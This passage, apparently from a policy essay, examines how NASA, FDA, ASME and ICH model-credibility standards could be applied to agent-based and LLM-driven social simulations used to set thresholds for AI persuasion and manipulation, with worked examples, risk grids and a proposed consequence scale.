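# Applying engineering and regulatory model credibility standards to social simulations used for AI influence thresholds

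## Social simulations, AI influence thresholds and the origin of credibility standards

A model credibility standard is a procedure for deciding how far to trust a computer model for a particular decision. Engineers and regulators wrote the main ones for spacecraft, medical devices, medicines and environmental rules. Credibility here means trust supported by evidence, and it is judged separately for each use. For example, a program may be credible for ranking two heat shields but not for predicting the temperature at which either will fail.

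A social simulation is a computer model in which many simulated people act and affect one another. Such simulations could help AI developers and regulators decide how much persuasive or manipulative power an AI system may have before it needs safeguards. Before relying on a simulation for this, they need to know whether it is credible enough, and engineers have spent two decades working out how to make that kind of judgement.

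### Agent-based models and simulated populations

An agent-based model simulates a population as individual agents. The modeller gives each agent a state, such as an opinion, and a rule for changing it, links the agents in a network and runs the program. The result for the whole population comes from the agents' interactions and is not specified in advance.

Suppose ten people sit in a circle and each talks only to the two people alongside. All ten oppose a ballot measure until a chatbot persuades one of them to support it, and nobody who supports it ever switches back. If a person switches once at least one neighbour supports the measure, three people support it after one round, five after two and all ten after five. If a person switches only when both neighbours support it, the chatbot's one convert remains the only supporter. Under this stricter rule, the result also depends on where the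 converts sit. Two converts with one person between them win that person over, and the count stops at three, while two converts on opposite sides of the circle win over nobody.

The chatbot directly converts one person in ten under both rules, but the group ends up either 10% or 100% converted, depending on which rule the modeller chose.

In a simulated population, a language model replaces that rule. The program sends the model a description of a person, a record of what the person has seen and heard, and a question about what the person does next, then feeds the reply back into the simulated world. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 recent studies of this kind. The agents typically have components for memory, reflection, planning and communication. Generative Agents, an early and much-cited example, had 25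 agents in a small virtual town, while AgentSociety has more than 10,000 and SocioVerse draws on a pool of profiles associated with 10 million real users.

With a language model driving the agents, the modeller no longer has to invent a rule for how people change their minds, but nobody can read the rule the agents follow. Taillandier and colleagues also warn that starting with varied agents does not guarantee varied behaviour later, because the model's training may pull them all towards socially normal answers. In the circle of ten, this would in effect change how easily everyone switches, and the modeller might not notice.

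They sort the uses of simulated populations into four grades:

- Games and role-play, where a plausible story is enough, are a good use.
- Exploring hypotheses is defensible if the patterns survive new random seeds, reworded prompts and a change of language model, and if data could prove them wrong.
- Explaining causes requires embedding the language model in a conventional agent-based model whose mechanisms people can inspect.
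- Precise numerical prediction, such as forecasting an election or the effect of a policy, has no methodological support at present.

A numerical limit on an AI system's persuasive power would fall in or near the last grade. The verdict applies to off-the-shelf language models used without such constraints, and the reviewers leave open whether the obstacle is permanent.

### Why anyone would want a simulation to set a threshold

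An AI influence threshold is a stated level of persuasive or manipulative effect at which an AI system must be given safeguards, restricted or withheld. The obvious way to measure such an effect is a randomised trial, and Google DeepMind (2026) described one in March 2026. Researchers recorded each participant's attitude, then randomly assigned participants to a comparison group without AI or to a group with either "non-explicit steering" or "explicit steering" by the AI system. Afterwards they measured attitudes again, observed participants' behaviour, and surveyed and debriefed them.

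Such a trial can show whether the AI system influenced the people who interacted with it. The feared harm is to a whole society, such as a swung election or a public that no longer agrees on basic facts. Whether influence on individuals leads to that harm also depends on conversations at home, rival campaigns, news coverage and any defences people build once they notice the manipulation. No one can run the same national election with and without a manipulative chatbot, and it would be wrong to try. A simulation can instead be used to estimate the effect on society from the trial result.

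The threshold depends on three quantities: *e*, the shift in opinion that a trial finds among individuals; *S(e)*, the population-wide shift that the simulation returns; and *H*, the largest population-wide shift that the decision-maker will accept. If *S* rises with *e*, the threshold is the largest *e* for which *S(e)* ≤ *H*. In the simplest case, *S(e)* = *k* × *e*, where *k* is the factor by which society amplifies or dampens the individual effect, and the threshold is *H*/*k*. If *H* is 2 percentage points, the threshold is 2 points when *k* = 1 and half a point when *k* = 4. The trial supplies *e*, but *k* comes from the simulation, and a fourfold error in *k* produces a fourfold error in the threshold.

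### Three models and two kinds of influence

The word "model" can mean three things here. AI developers use it for the product they are about to release. Engineers use it for a computer representation of a real system, which in this case is the simulated society. It can also mean the language model that the simulated people run on, if they use one. Clearer names for these are the assessed AI system, the simulation, and the language model that plays the agents. The first and third can be the same product. In that case, the assessed AI system is trying to persuade copies of itself, and its success rate may reflect that similarity more than how human beings would respond.

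"Influence" has two meanings here. An AI influence threshold limits an AI system's effect on people. In the credibility standards, model influence is the weight that a model's output carries in a decision relative to the other evidence. Either can be high when the other is low. For example, a simulation of a chatbot's effects has almost no model influence if good trials and field data have already settled that the chatbot is highly manipulative, but its model influence is as high as it can be if it is the only evidence that a chatbot is harmless.

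### How developers and the EU word their thresholds

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and kept it in the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). An AI system reaches the threshold when its interactions with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes settings, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold is not numerical, and the company labels it exploratory.

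A trial can test the first part of the definition, whether the AI system changes beliefs and behaviour, but not the second, harm at severe scale. A simulation might provide evidence on the second part. In this part of the framework, Google DeepMind already relies on forecasts of how a population would react. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of the AI system because it expects harm from manipulation to unfold more slowly and considers social defences against it viable. Once an AI system reaches the level, the company requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before release outside the company.

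OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first, beta version had tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, on a scale from low to critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not state which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet. It said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse.

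One critic told Fortune (2025) that the downgrade looked like a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher, speaking anonymously, found it reasonable to handle the problem through terms of service, and added that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than help with a biological weapon. If the main obstacle to including persuasion is measuring it, a simulation would weaken the case for leaving it out, provided the simulation is credible. Otherwise, it would only hide the measurement problem.

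On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It again names harmful manipulation as a risk, defined as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. The framework sets three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The company's general yardstick for severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and it is hard to see how a manipulated election would be measured on that scale. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was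 also revising its older framework, prompted by hacking ability rather than persuasion.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, and harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. However, the chapter has each signatory describe and justify its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk (European Commission, *Safety & Security Chapter*). The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) complained that the language on democratic processes is too abstract to act on, and asked for concrete threats such as vote suppression. The complaint has some force, because OpenAI's governance framework, which also serves as its public summary under the Code, has no tier for manipulation.

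Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's rules for assessing risk don't specify how good a simulation must be before its output can count. Google DeepMind mentions early-warning evaluations, expert assessment, threat modelling and monitoring after release. OpenAI lists similar methods and considers how robust an evaluation's methods are, but doesn't grade them. The European Commission's chapter calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, much as the engineering standards do. Its detailed requirements for full evaluations are in an appendix.

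### Verification, validation, calibration and uncertainty

The standards rely mainly on four terms. The definitions here follow NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) and, for the last term, its accompanying handbook (NASA, 2026).

**Verification** is checking that the program does what its design says. It should catch, for example, a programmer typing "more than one" supporting neighbour where the design for the circle of ten calls for "at least one". With that error, the program still runs but gives 10% instead of 100%.

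**Validation** means finding out how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. For example, a modeller might compare the simulated spread of support with weekly polls from a real town. The polls are the comparator, which NASA calls the referent.

**Calibration** means adjusting the model's parameters so that it agrees better with a comparator. For instance, a modeller might change how many supporting neighbours a person needs until the simulated curve matches the polls. This match is weak evidence of validity, because the modeller chose the parameters to produce it. Polls from a second town, not used in the calibration, are a fairer test.

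**Uncertainty quantification** means identifying every relevant source of uncertainty and putting numbers on the uncertainty in the inputs and outputs. NASA distinguishes chance variation in the system from lack of knowledge about it. Chance determines which people meet the chatbot, and repeated runs will show how much the results vary because of it. Uncertainty about which switching rule real people follow comes from lack of knowledge, and more runs under the wrong rule won't reduce it. Someone who can't tell which rule holds should report the answer for the circle of ten as anything from 10% to 100%.

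### Where the standards came from

NASA's standard for models and simulations goes back to an action in a 2004 agency report, *A Renewed Commitment to Excellence*. It also reflects related findings by the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. NASA issued an interim version in December 2006, the baseline in July 2008 and the current revision B in March 2024. The standard's 43 requirements cover what modellers must do and report, but leave the methods to each discipline.

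NASA had a particular need for a credibility standard because it depends on models more than most industries do. A commercial aircraft maker can fly a new design for many hours before anyone depends on it, but NASA often builds one-of-a-kind systems that it cannot fully test where they will operate. Anyone who fears that an AI system will damage a society is in a similar position, because a full test would mean letting the damage happen.

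Other bodies wrote versions for their own fields. In 2009, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidance on models used in environmental regulation, which outside reviewers and courts also examine. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) followed in 2018 with V&V 40, for computer models of medical devices. Its procedure, which the US Food and Drug Administration later built on, starts from the question the model has to help answer. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules, issued M15, on models in drug development, in 2026. NASA lists both the EPA guidance and V&V 40 among the texts it reviewed for its handbook.

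The credibility standards share the idea that a model needs more evidence when a wrong decision would do more harm and when the decision depends more on the model. NASA combines these two factors into a grade called criticality, which it uses to inform the minimum levels that the evidence must reach. A rough simulation may therefore be good enough for choosing which trial to run next, but it falls far short as the sole basis for releasing an AI system to hundreds of millions of people.

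These standards were developed for physical, biological and environmental systems. NASA wrote its standard mainly for the design, manufacture and operation of its own hardware, though it encourages wider use, and the 2026 handbook adds guidance on artificial intelligence models. An engineer who doubts a model of a wing panel can build another panel and repeat the impact test under the same conditions, but an election campaign can't be repeated that way because voters remember the previous one.

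## Stating the question and the simulation's role in answering it

Under V&V 40, the mechanical engineers' standard for medical devices, an assessor writes down the question to be answered and the model's role in answering it before weighing any evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept this starting point in its own guidance based on the standard, *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023), which is advice with no legal force of its own. The FDA noted that device makers often submitted models without a clear argument for trusting them in the proposed role.

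### The nine steps

Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, went through the procedure in an FDA webinar of the same title (2024):

1. State the question of interest.
2. State the context of use, meaning the model's role in answering that question.
3. Assess model risk, from the harm a wrong decision would do and the weight the model carries in it.
4. Choose which kinds of evidence to collect, such as tests of the code or comparisons with real data.
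5. Set credibility goals: a target level of rigour for each aspect of that evidence.
6. Explain in advance why the planned evidence would be enough, and preferably show FDA the plan.
7. Gather the evidence.
8. Judge whether the evidence actually obtained is enough.
9. Write a report on the model's credibility, separate from the report on its results.

V&V 40 assumes that modellers can check their work against a well-controlled bench test, such as measuring how much a metal implant heats up under the radio waves of an MRI scanner. FDA added other kinds of evidence, including a comparison between a group of simulated patients and statistics from a real patient population. This makes FDA's version the better fit for a simulated society, because nobody has a bench test for a society.

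Teams sometimes have to return to an earlier step. ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, a set of slides from the drafting committee that predates the standard, warns that a team that can't carry out its plan may have to redefine the context of use, which changes the risk and therefore the evidence required.

### The question of interest

The question of interest is the specific question, decision or concern that the model will help settle. It should be about the real world and not the model, according to Pathmanathan, and it should be narrower than "Is the device safe?" A better question is whether the device resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads its makers anticipate.

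"Is this chatbot manipulative?" is too broad, and "Does the simulation reproduce the way opinions polarise?" is about the model rather than the chatbot. A usable question would be "If this chatbot goes on general release eight weeks before the referendum, will it move the result by more than 2 percentage points?" *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) notes that experiments could in practice answer the questions that device makers bring to a model. This suggests testing the wording by checking that the question makes sense to someone who has never heard of the simulation.

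Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation gives no population, period or amount. Anyone using a simulation to show that an AI system was below it would have to supply all three.

Stating the question without mentioning the model is harder than it looks. Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation*, applied the nine steps to a simulated patient. The simulated patient is used to test software that gradually weans people off a ventilator, much as a simulated society would be used to test a persuasive AI system. Their opening questions are about the software, namely whether it keeps breathing rate, breath volume and exhaled carbon dioxide within set ranges, and how often the patient and ventilator fall out of sync.

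They then derive a further question, whether the simulated patient represents these quantities credibly enough to support the test. This question breaks Pathmanathan's rule because it is about the model. That is harmless here because the earlier questions about the software determine what the simulated patient has to get right. Without them, there would be no way to tell how credible the simulated patient needs to be.

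### The context of use

A context of use describes what the model represents and how its output will help answer the question. Pathmanathan also wants it to cover the type of modelling, the main inputs and outputs, and any other evidence used to answer the question. In the implant example, the company combines the simulation's predictions with physical fatigue tests to estimate a safety factor.

The other evidence is easy to leave out, but an assessor can't grade model influence from a statement that mentions only the model.

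Hennigs and colleagues intend their simulated patient to stand in for animal tests of automated ventilator functions for adults, and decision-makers will also have bench tests, studies in living subjects and clinical data. They rule out using it to guide a patient's care, and they state that good results from the planned simulated trial would not show that the weaning software is safe or effective. Such exclusions would be especially useful for a social simulation, because people can easily share its charts without the surrounding text.

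### Why credibility belongs to a use

One test record can't support every use of a model. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how bone remodels around the stem of an artificial hip. Engineers may check it against strain measurements on a synthetic bone loaded in a controlled experiment. These measurements are good support for the model's predictions about strain in synthetic bone. They are much weaker support for the same program's predictions about living patients, who differ in anatomy and bone tissue and load their hips in many ways.

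Adding detail to the model doesn't solve this. Viceconti and colleagues warn that a more complex model usually needs more parameters, some of them very uncertain, and that this complexity can make basic errors harder to find.

NASA distinguishes between a model's intended, permissible, and proposed uses. The intended use is the purpose its developers initially have in mind, which shapes the design and the tests. The permissible use is what the model is formally allowed for after those tests. The proposed use is the specific job someone later wants it to do. If the proposed use goes beyond the permissible one, NASA's options are to narrow the proposal or proceed at risk.

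Suppose a university team builds a simulation to study how rumours spread through group chats. The simulation matches data on how far messages travel among adults in one country, so the team approves it for comparing ways to slow messages in that country. A regulator then proposes using it to set a persuasion threshold for chatbots. This goes well beyond the approved use, because the team never tested whether people who received a message changed their minds.

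V&V 40 starts from a question and works towards a model. NASA's terms are more useful when a model already exists and people keep using it for new purposes, which is likely to happen with general-purpose simulated populations such as AgentSociety. NASA also defines an "actual use", which is what people in fact used the model for. Recording it would show, for instance, that people had used a chart made for comparing safeguards to argue about where to set the threshold.

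### Purposes in social simulation

Social simulation researchers have developed similar advice of their own. They distinguish seven purposes that a model can serve:

- **Prediction:** anticipating data that the modeller doesn't yet know, accurately enough to be useful.
- **Explanation:** showing how certain mechanisms could have produced data that are already known.
- **Description:** recording what matters about a particular case.
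- **Theoretical exposition:** working out how a set of mechanisms behaves in general, with no claim about the real world.
- **Illustration:** making an idea clear through an example.
- **Analogy:** offering an informal way to think about something else.
- **Social learning:** helping a group of people reach a shared understanding.

The modeller has to declare a model's purpose, as with a context of use, and success at one purpose doesn't carry over to another. Farmers in the Cévennes National Park in southern France took part in role-playing sessions about pine trees spreading into their pastures, then asked to use the agent-based model behind the sessions to plan land management. The model had helped them understand the problem but was not designed for planning, so the modellers produced a new version with finer spatial detail.

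A model's purpose is less specific than its context of use because it identifies a kind of claim, such as a prediction, but not the decision that the claim will inform. A forecast made for a seminar and a number that a regulator writes into a rule are both predictions. An assessor who knows only that a model is meant for prediction doesn't know what other evidence exists or who would be harmed by an error.

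The list of purposes, however, covers uses that V&V 40 handles badly. FDA, following V&V 40, defines credibility as trust in a model's *predictive* capability. That suits a calculation of stress in an implant, but not a simulation run only to find out what a mechanism could do. Comparison with real data is essential for prediction but irrelevant to theoretical exposition, where the main danger is a bug in the program. Modellers of social simulations would do well to state both the purpose and the context of use.

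### Three contexts of use for one simulation

A rule-based simulation might model 10,000 adults in one country during the eight weeks before a referendum. Some talk to the assessed AI system, which shifts their opinions by the trial effect *e*. They also talk to friends, encounter rival campaigns and may grow suspicious. The simulation returns the population-wide shift in opinion, which gives the amplification factor *k*.

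A research team might use it to choose which mechanism to study next:

> The question of interest is whether our next field experiment should measure how often friends pass on a chatbot's arguments or how quickly people become suspicious of the chatbot. The context of use is as follows. We will vary the strength of each mechanism in the simulation across its plausible range and see which one changes the population-wide shift more. We will consider the answer alongside published experiments and the cost of each study. We will not treat any output as an estimate for a real country.

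"To explore how AI persuasion spreads" would also describe these runs, but readers wouldn't learn from it that only the ranking of the two mechanisms matters, and they could mistake a curve rising to 6 points for a forecast. Something similar happened with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book based on a computer model of the world economy, population and resources. It presented its curves as tendencies, not exact predictions, yet critics attacked them as failed predictions. This was partly because the book also recommended the model to decision-makers without making clear how they should use it.

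The same simulation could help a developer choose between two safeguards:

> The question of interest is whether a warning label on the chatbot's political answers or a daily limit on political conversations would leave the smaller average shift in voting intention by polling day. In the context of use, randomised trials will supply the chatbot's effect on individuals under each safeguard, and the simulation will estimate which safeguard gives the smaller population-wide shift and how often that ranking holds across plausible settings. Surveys from an earlier, limited release will provide a further check. We will not use the simulation to decide whether a safeguard is needed at all.

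Suppose the trials find an effect of 0.6 points with the label and 0.8 with the limit. If *k* is the same under both safeguards, the population-wide shift is smaller with the label whether *k* is 1 or 4, so the trials are enough to choose between them without the simulation. But the label might also prompt people to talk, which could raise *k*. If *k* is 3 with the label and 2 with the limit, the shifts are 1.8 and 1.6 points, and the limit is better.

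The simulation is therefore useful only if it captures how each safeguard changes the conversations that follow. If the stated purpose is only "to compare safeguards," a reviewer has no reason to check this and cannot tell whether "better" refers to the average voter or to the most easily persuaded group, for whom the safeguards might rank differently.

A regulator might want the simulation to supply the number at which a safeguard becomes compulsory:

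> The question of interest is how large an effect a chatbot may have on individuals, as measured in our standard four-week trial, before the safeguard becomes compulsory, if the population-wide shift must not exceed 2 points. The context of use is that the simulation will supply a range for *k*, and we will divide 2 points by the highest plausible *k* and use the result as the threshold for every chatbot on general release in this country. Trials will measure *e* for each chatbot. We have no other evidence about *k*.

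The last sentence is uncomfortable to write, and writers can easily avoid it with the phrase "to inform the threshold." That phrase could describe a regulator who copies the simulation's number into a rule, or one who glances at it after reading ten field studies.

It also conceals the choice of *k*. If the plausible values run from 1 to 4, whether a chatbot with a measured effect of 1 point needs the safeguard depends on which value is chosen. A developer free to choose the length of the trial could also get under the threshold by running a short one, if four weeks of use shift opinions more than a single conversation does.

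A participant at the FDA webinar raised a comparable case, asking whether a company that couldn't practically run clinical tests could win approval for a device in the highest risk class using computer models alone. Finn Donaldson, who leads a team of reviewers, thought it possible in theory but expected it to be quite challenging in practice, because the model's influence would be at its maximum.

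### Does a social simulation count as mechanistic?

FDA's guidance covers physics-based, mechanistic and other first-principles models, but not standalone statistical or machine-learning models. A first-principles model uses equations that express knowledge of how a system works, such as Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. To build a data-driven model, modellers fit a formula or train a program on observations. Pathmanathan acknowledged that the two types have no clear line between them.

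The exclusion applies to the model that represents the world, not to the product under test. Hennigs and colleagues recommend mechanistic patient models partly for testing AI-based ventilator control. Similarly, a machine-learning chatbot can be tested in a simulated society that is not itself a machine-learning system.

A rule-based social simulation is mechanistic in form. A rule such as "switch once one neighbour supports the measure" specifies a cause and an effect, and anyone can read it, change it and trace the consequences. Biomedical modellers already apply V&V 40's concepts to agent-based models, including a model of how a vaccine-induced immune response affects bacteria in the lung.

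Physics gives engineers well-tested laws and a good idea of which processes they can ignore. Social scientists often don't know which processes are essential, and one that nobody thought to include could change the result completely. If a modeller chose the switching rule because it reproduced past polls, the rule is closer to a fitted curve than to a law of motion. A rule-based simulation can go through the nine steps, but its builders need separate evidence for the rules.

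When a model mixes both kinds, FDA recommends separating them as far as possible, applying the guidance to the first-principles parts and seeking other advice on the rest. This separation works poorly for a simulated population because, although ordinary program rules may control who meets whom and when, the language model determines whether anyone changes their mind, which is what the decision-maker wants to know. FDA covers AI models in separate draft guidance.

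## Grading risk by the consequence of error and the weight given to the simulation

After stating the question and the context of use, an assessor grades model risk, which determines how much evidence the simulation needs. The grade combines decision consequence, which is the harm from a wrong decision, and model influence, which is the weight given to the simulation in making that decision. NASA calls its version of the grade criticality and provides a grid for finding it.

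### NASA's criticality grid

NASA uses five levels of consequence and five of influence, which gives 25 cells:

| Model influence | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | green | yellow | red | red | red |
| 4: Significant | green | yellow | yellow | red | red |
| 3: Moderate | green | yellow | yellow | yellow | red |
| 2: Minor | green | green | green | yellow | yellow |
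| 1: Negligible | green | green | green | green | yellow |

A model in a red cell is a clear candidate for meeting all of the standard's requirements. For a model in a yellow cell, project managers and NASA's delegated Technical Authority decide together whether to apply the requirements. The Technical Authority also approves departures from the standard. For a model in a green cell, there is no pressing reason to apply the requirements, though a team may still use the standard as a guide.

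A cell in the grid is green if a wrong decision would do negligible harm, even when the model is the only evidence. It is at least yellow if the harm would be catastrophic, even when the model has little influence on the decision. A project can change the grid, redefine the levels or use another method, as long as it records what it did.

### How other evidence sets the model's influence

NASA assesses a model's influence by considering the other evidence available to the decision-maker. This evidence can be data on the real system in its real environment, data on a similar system in a similar environment, or results from another credible model.

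| Model influence | Other evidence available |
|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | None of any kind |
| 4: Significant | Nothing on the real system, but either ample data on a similar system or credible results from another model |
| 3: Moderate | Ample data on a similar system, with either limited data on the real system or credible results from another model |
| 2: Minor | Some data on the real system; or limited data on it, some on a similar system and credible results from another model |
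| 1: Negligible | Ample data on the real system; or some data on it, data on a similar system and credible results from another model |

NASA doesn't put numbers on "limited", "some" and "ample", and its levels don't cover every combination of data. A developer whose only data come from a survey of users in one small pilot release fits none of the levels. The cautious choice would be "significant", since "moderate" also requires ample data on a similar system.

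A simulation will usually score "controlling" for influence when nobody has yet observed the effect it simulates. In the referendum example, the real system is the whole country during the campaign, with the chatbot on general release, so it can't be observed before the release. A randomised trial measures only the effect on individuals, *e*, which leaves the simulation as the only source for the amplification factor, *k*. An assessor who counted the trial as data on the real system might still grade the simulation's influence as minor. Assessors should therefore grade influence separately for each quantity that the simulation supplies.

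People worry about the new chatbot because it may persuade in ways that television advertising and earlier chatbots could not, so the plentiful data on those systems may not apply to it. Results from another model don't help much either, because that model must also be credible, and a second simulation of the same unseen effect has the same shortage of data to test it against. If both simulated populations run on the same language model, their results may also agree for reasons unrelated to how people behave.

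The grid is red for any consequence rated moderate or higher when the simulation has controlling influence. That influence can fall later, for instance if a developer releases the chatbot in stages and measures the effects. For a catastrophic consequence, the cell stays red until influence drops to "minor", and then it turns only yellow. Minor influence requires the regulator to have at least some data from the real society, or limited data backed by both a similar case and a credible second model.

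### ICH M15's three-level ratings

The drug guideline M15 is less elaborate. ICH adopted the final text in January 2026, and the US FDA issued it in June as *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026). It lists agent-based models among the methods it covers. Drug developers rate model influence, the consequence of a wrong decision and model risk as low, medium or high, and must justify each rating.

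M15 defines model influence as the *intended* weight of the model's results, considering the other evidence. The rating should generally be high if the model is the sole support for the decision, and it may be low or medium if there is considerable other evidence. NASA's approach is similar, but the two can give different ratings. Suppose a regulator has ample field data on a chatbot but ignores them and copies the simulation's number into a rule. The simulation's influence is negligible under NASA's table because good data exist, but high under M15 because the regulator gave the simulation all the weight. M15's definition is safer for AI influence thresholds, provided that the regulator is honest about the basis for the decision.

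Under M15, developers rate consequence by both how severe the harm could be and how likely a wrong decision is to lead to it, whereas NASA's table covers only severity. Likelihood matters for elections because a threshold that is too high does no damage unless someone releases a chatbot whose influence falls between the correct threshold and the one used, and even then it changes the result only if the vote is close.

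This reasoning can become circular, however. If the only evidence that harm is unlikely comes from the simulation, its output lowers the risk rating and therefore the amount of evidence required to support the simulation. An assessor should rate likelihood without using that output.

Model risk is low when influence and consequence are both low, and high when both are high. When they differ, M15 allows the factor that matters more in the case at hand to determine the overall grade, and the developer explains why. A simulation that carries little weight in a decision about a national election could therefore have a high or a low model risk, depending on the developer's argument. NASA's grid always rates the same case yellow. Two assessors using M15 are more likely to disagree, but their written explanations will show where they differ.

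M15 separately rates model impact, which is how far the proposed use departs from regulatory standards, or from expectations where no standard exists. If regulators expect a randomised trial as evidence about persuasion, a proposal to rely on a simulation instead would rate high. The rating is mainly a prompt to talk to the regulator early.

### A consequence scale for harm to a society

The consequence half of the grid is harder to apply to social simulations. NASA's table covers injury to people, damage to hardware and facilities, lost capability, delay, cost and failure to meet the mission's goals. An injury that needs first aid is minor, and death is catastrophic. In NASA's example for cost, an overrun below 5% of the programme's budget is minor and one above 15% is catastrophic.

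A manipulated election may cause no injuries, physical damage or delays. An assessor who used the table unchanged could therefore grade the consequence as negligible, a column in which every cell is green.

Governments already grade harms of this kind when they compare threats to national security. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a Dutch network of research institutes and intelligence services, uses five classes, from A (limited) to E (catastrophic), in its guideline *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022). The guideline's criteria include "violation of the democratic constitutional system" and "societal impact", as translated by RIVM, the Dutch public health institute.

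The guideline also shows how to grade harms that have no natural unit. For loss of territory, analysts combine area and duration, so that losing less than 100 square kilometres for a few days is class A and losing more than 10,000 for half a year is class E. They move the result up a class if the area is densely populated. For damage to international standing, they count signs such as expelled diplomats, boycotts and threats against embassies, and consider how many different kinds occur. Analysts could grade the loss of public agreement on basic facts in a similar way.

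A scale for AI persuasion might look like this. The numbers are purely illustrative:

| Consequence | Public opinion | Elections | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Shift below 0.1 points | No measurable change in votes | Passing annoyance |
| Minor | 0.1 to 0.5 points | Less than a tenth of the shift needed to change the result | Distress that passes without treatment |
| Moderate | 0.5 to 2 points | A tenth to a half of that shift | Illness with full recovery after treatment |
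| Significant | 2 to 5 points | More than half of that shift, or a changed local result | Severe or long-lasting illness |
| Catastrophic | More than 5 points | A changed national result | Permanent disability or death |

As in the Dutch example, a shift in opinion could move up one level if it lasts more than a year. The assessor should use the worst of the three columns, not their average. The UK government's *National risk register of civil emergencies* scored psychological impact, including widespread loss of confidence, from 0 to 5 alongside deaths, illness, disruption and economic harm, then took the mean, so an event that scored 5 for psychological impact and 0 for everything else would score 1 overall.

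The scale grades the three uses of the referendum simulation differently. If the research team picks the wrong mechanism to study, it wastes an experiment but does the public negligible harm, so the cell is green whatever the simulation's influence. The regulator has no other evidence about *k*, so the simulation's influence on its decision is controlling. A fourfold error could let through a chatbot that shifts opinion by 8 points when the limit was 2. That consequence is rated catastrophic, and combined with controlling influence it makes the cell red.

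The developer's choice between a warning label and a daily limit is harder to grade. In the earlier example, choosing wrongly meant a shift of 1.8 points instead of 1.6. If the referendum would otherwise end 52 to 48, that 0.2-point difference is just under a tenth of the shift needed to change the result, so the consequence is minor. If it would end 50.1 to 49.9, the difference could reverse the result, which is catastrophic. Nobody knows the margin in advance. Under M15, the assessor can treat a reversal as severe but unlikely, but a cautious assessor using NASA's table has to grade the consequence as if the vote will be close.

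NASA counts one death as catastrophic, which suits a crew of seven. The UK's risk register, however, gave a "moderate" rating to a cyberattack that could kill up to 200 people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Among a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users, some will come to serious harm, and if a single death linked to the chatbot is catastrophic, almost every decision about its effects on mental health will fall in the last column. The alternative is to state how many deaths belong at each level, which few companies would want to do in public.

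NASA leaves such numbers to programme managers and the Technical Authority, who work for the same agency. An AI developer can't be left to set them alone, because it gains from a lenient scale, and neither can a government, because the party in power might benefit from the shift in question. An electoral commission could propose the election column and a health authority the mental health column. The legislature would have to approve the scale, preferably with opposition support, because how much change in public opinion a country should tolerate is a political judgement. These bodies should all agree on the numbers before anyone runs the simulation, so that people can't choose numbers that produce the colour they want.

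### Thresholds that are too lax or too strict

The scale so far covers only the harm from a threshold that is too lax, but one that is too strict can also do harm. If *k* is really 1 and the simulation returns 4, the regulator will impose safeguards on chatbots whose effect on society is a quarter of what was predicted. People may then lose a service that helped them check a politician's claim or find a counsellor, and the state will have restricted political conversation without good reason.

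The standards barely address this kind of error. NASA's rows for cost and schedule would cover some effects of excessive caution, such as the delay from an unnecessary redesign, but only effects on the programme. M15 defines the consequence of a wrong decision as its "potential negative effect" and gives patient safety and lack of efficacy as examples. Both are harms from accepting a drug that is dangerous or doesn't work. The definition could also cover harm to a patient who goes without a good drug because a model made it look useless, but the guideline doesn't mention this case.

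Engineers can often neglect the second error because an overbuilt bracket adds some weight and expense, and the organisation that overbuilt it pays for it. When an AI influence threshold is too cautious, the people who lose out are mostly members of the public who will never know what they missed.

The regulator in the referendum example divided 2 points by the highest plausible *k*, which makes the threshold less likely to be too lax and more likely to be too strict. This is sensible if lax thresholds do far more harm, but to know whether they do, the regulator has to grade the consequences of both errors. The scale would need a fourth column for needless restriction, ranging from a label that nobody minds to a ban that cuts a whole country off from a service it relies on. The regulator could then record both grades and use the higher one to set the model risk.

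Keeping both also helps modellers plan what evidence to collect, because the two errors need different tests. To check whether a threshold is too lax, they should look for conditions in which real people pass on a chatbot's arguments more readily than the simulated people do. To check whether it is too strict, they should look for defences that the simulation lacks, such as people growing suspicious or hearing from the other side.

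### The case against risk grids

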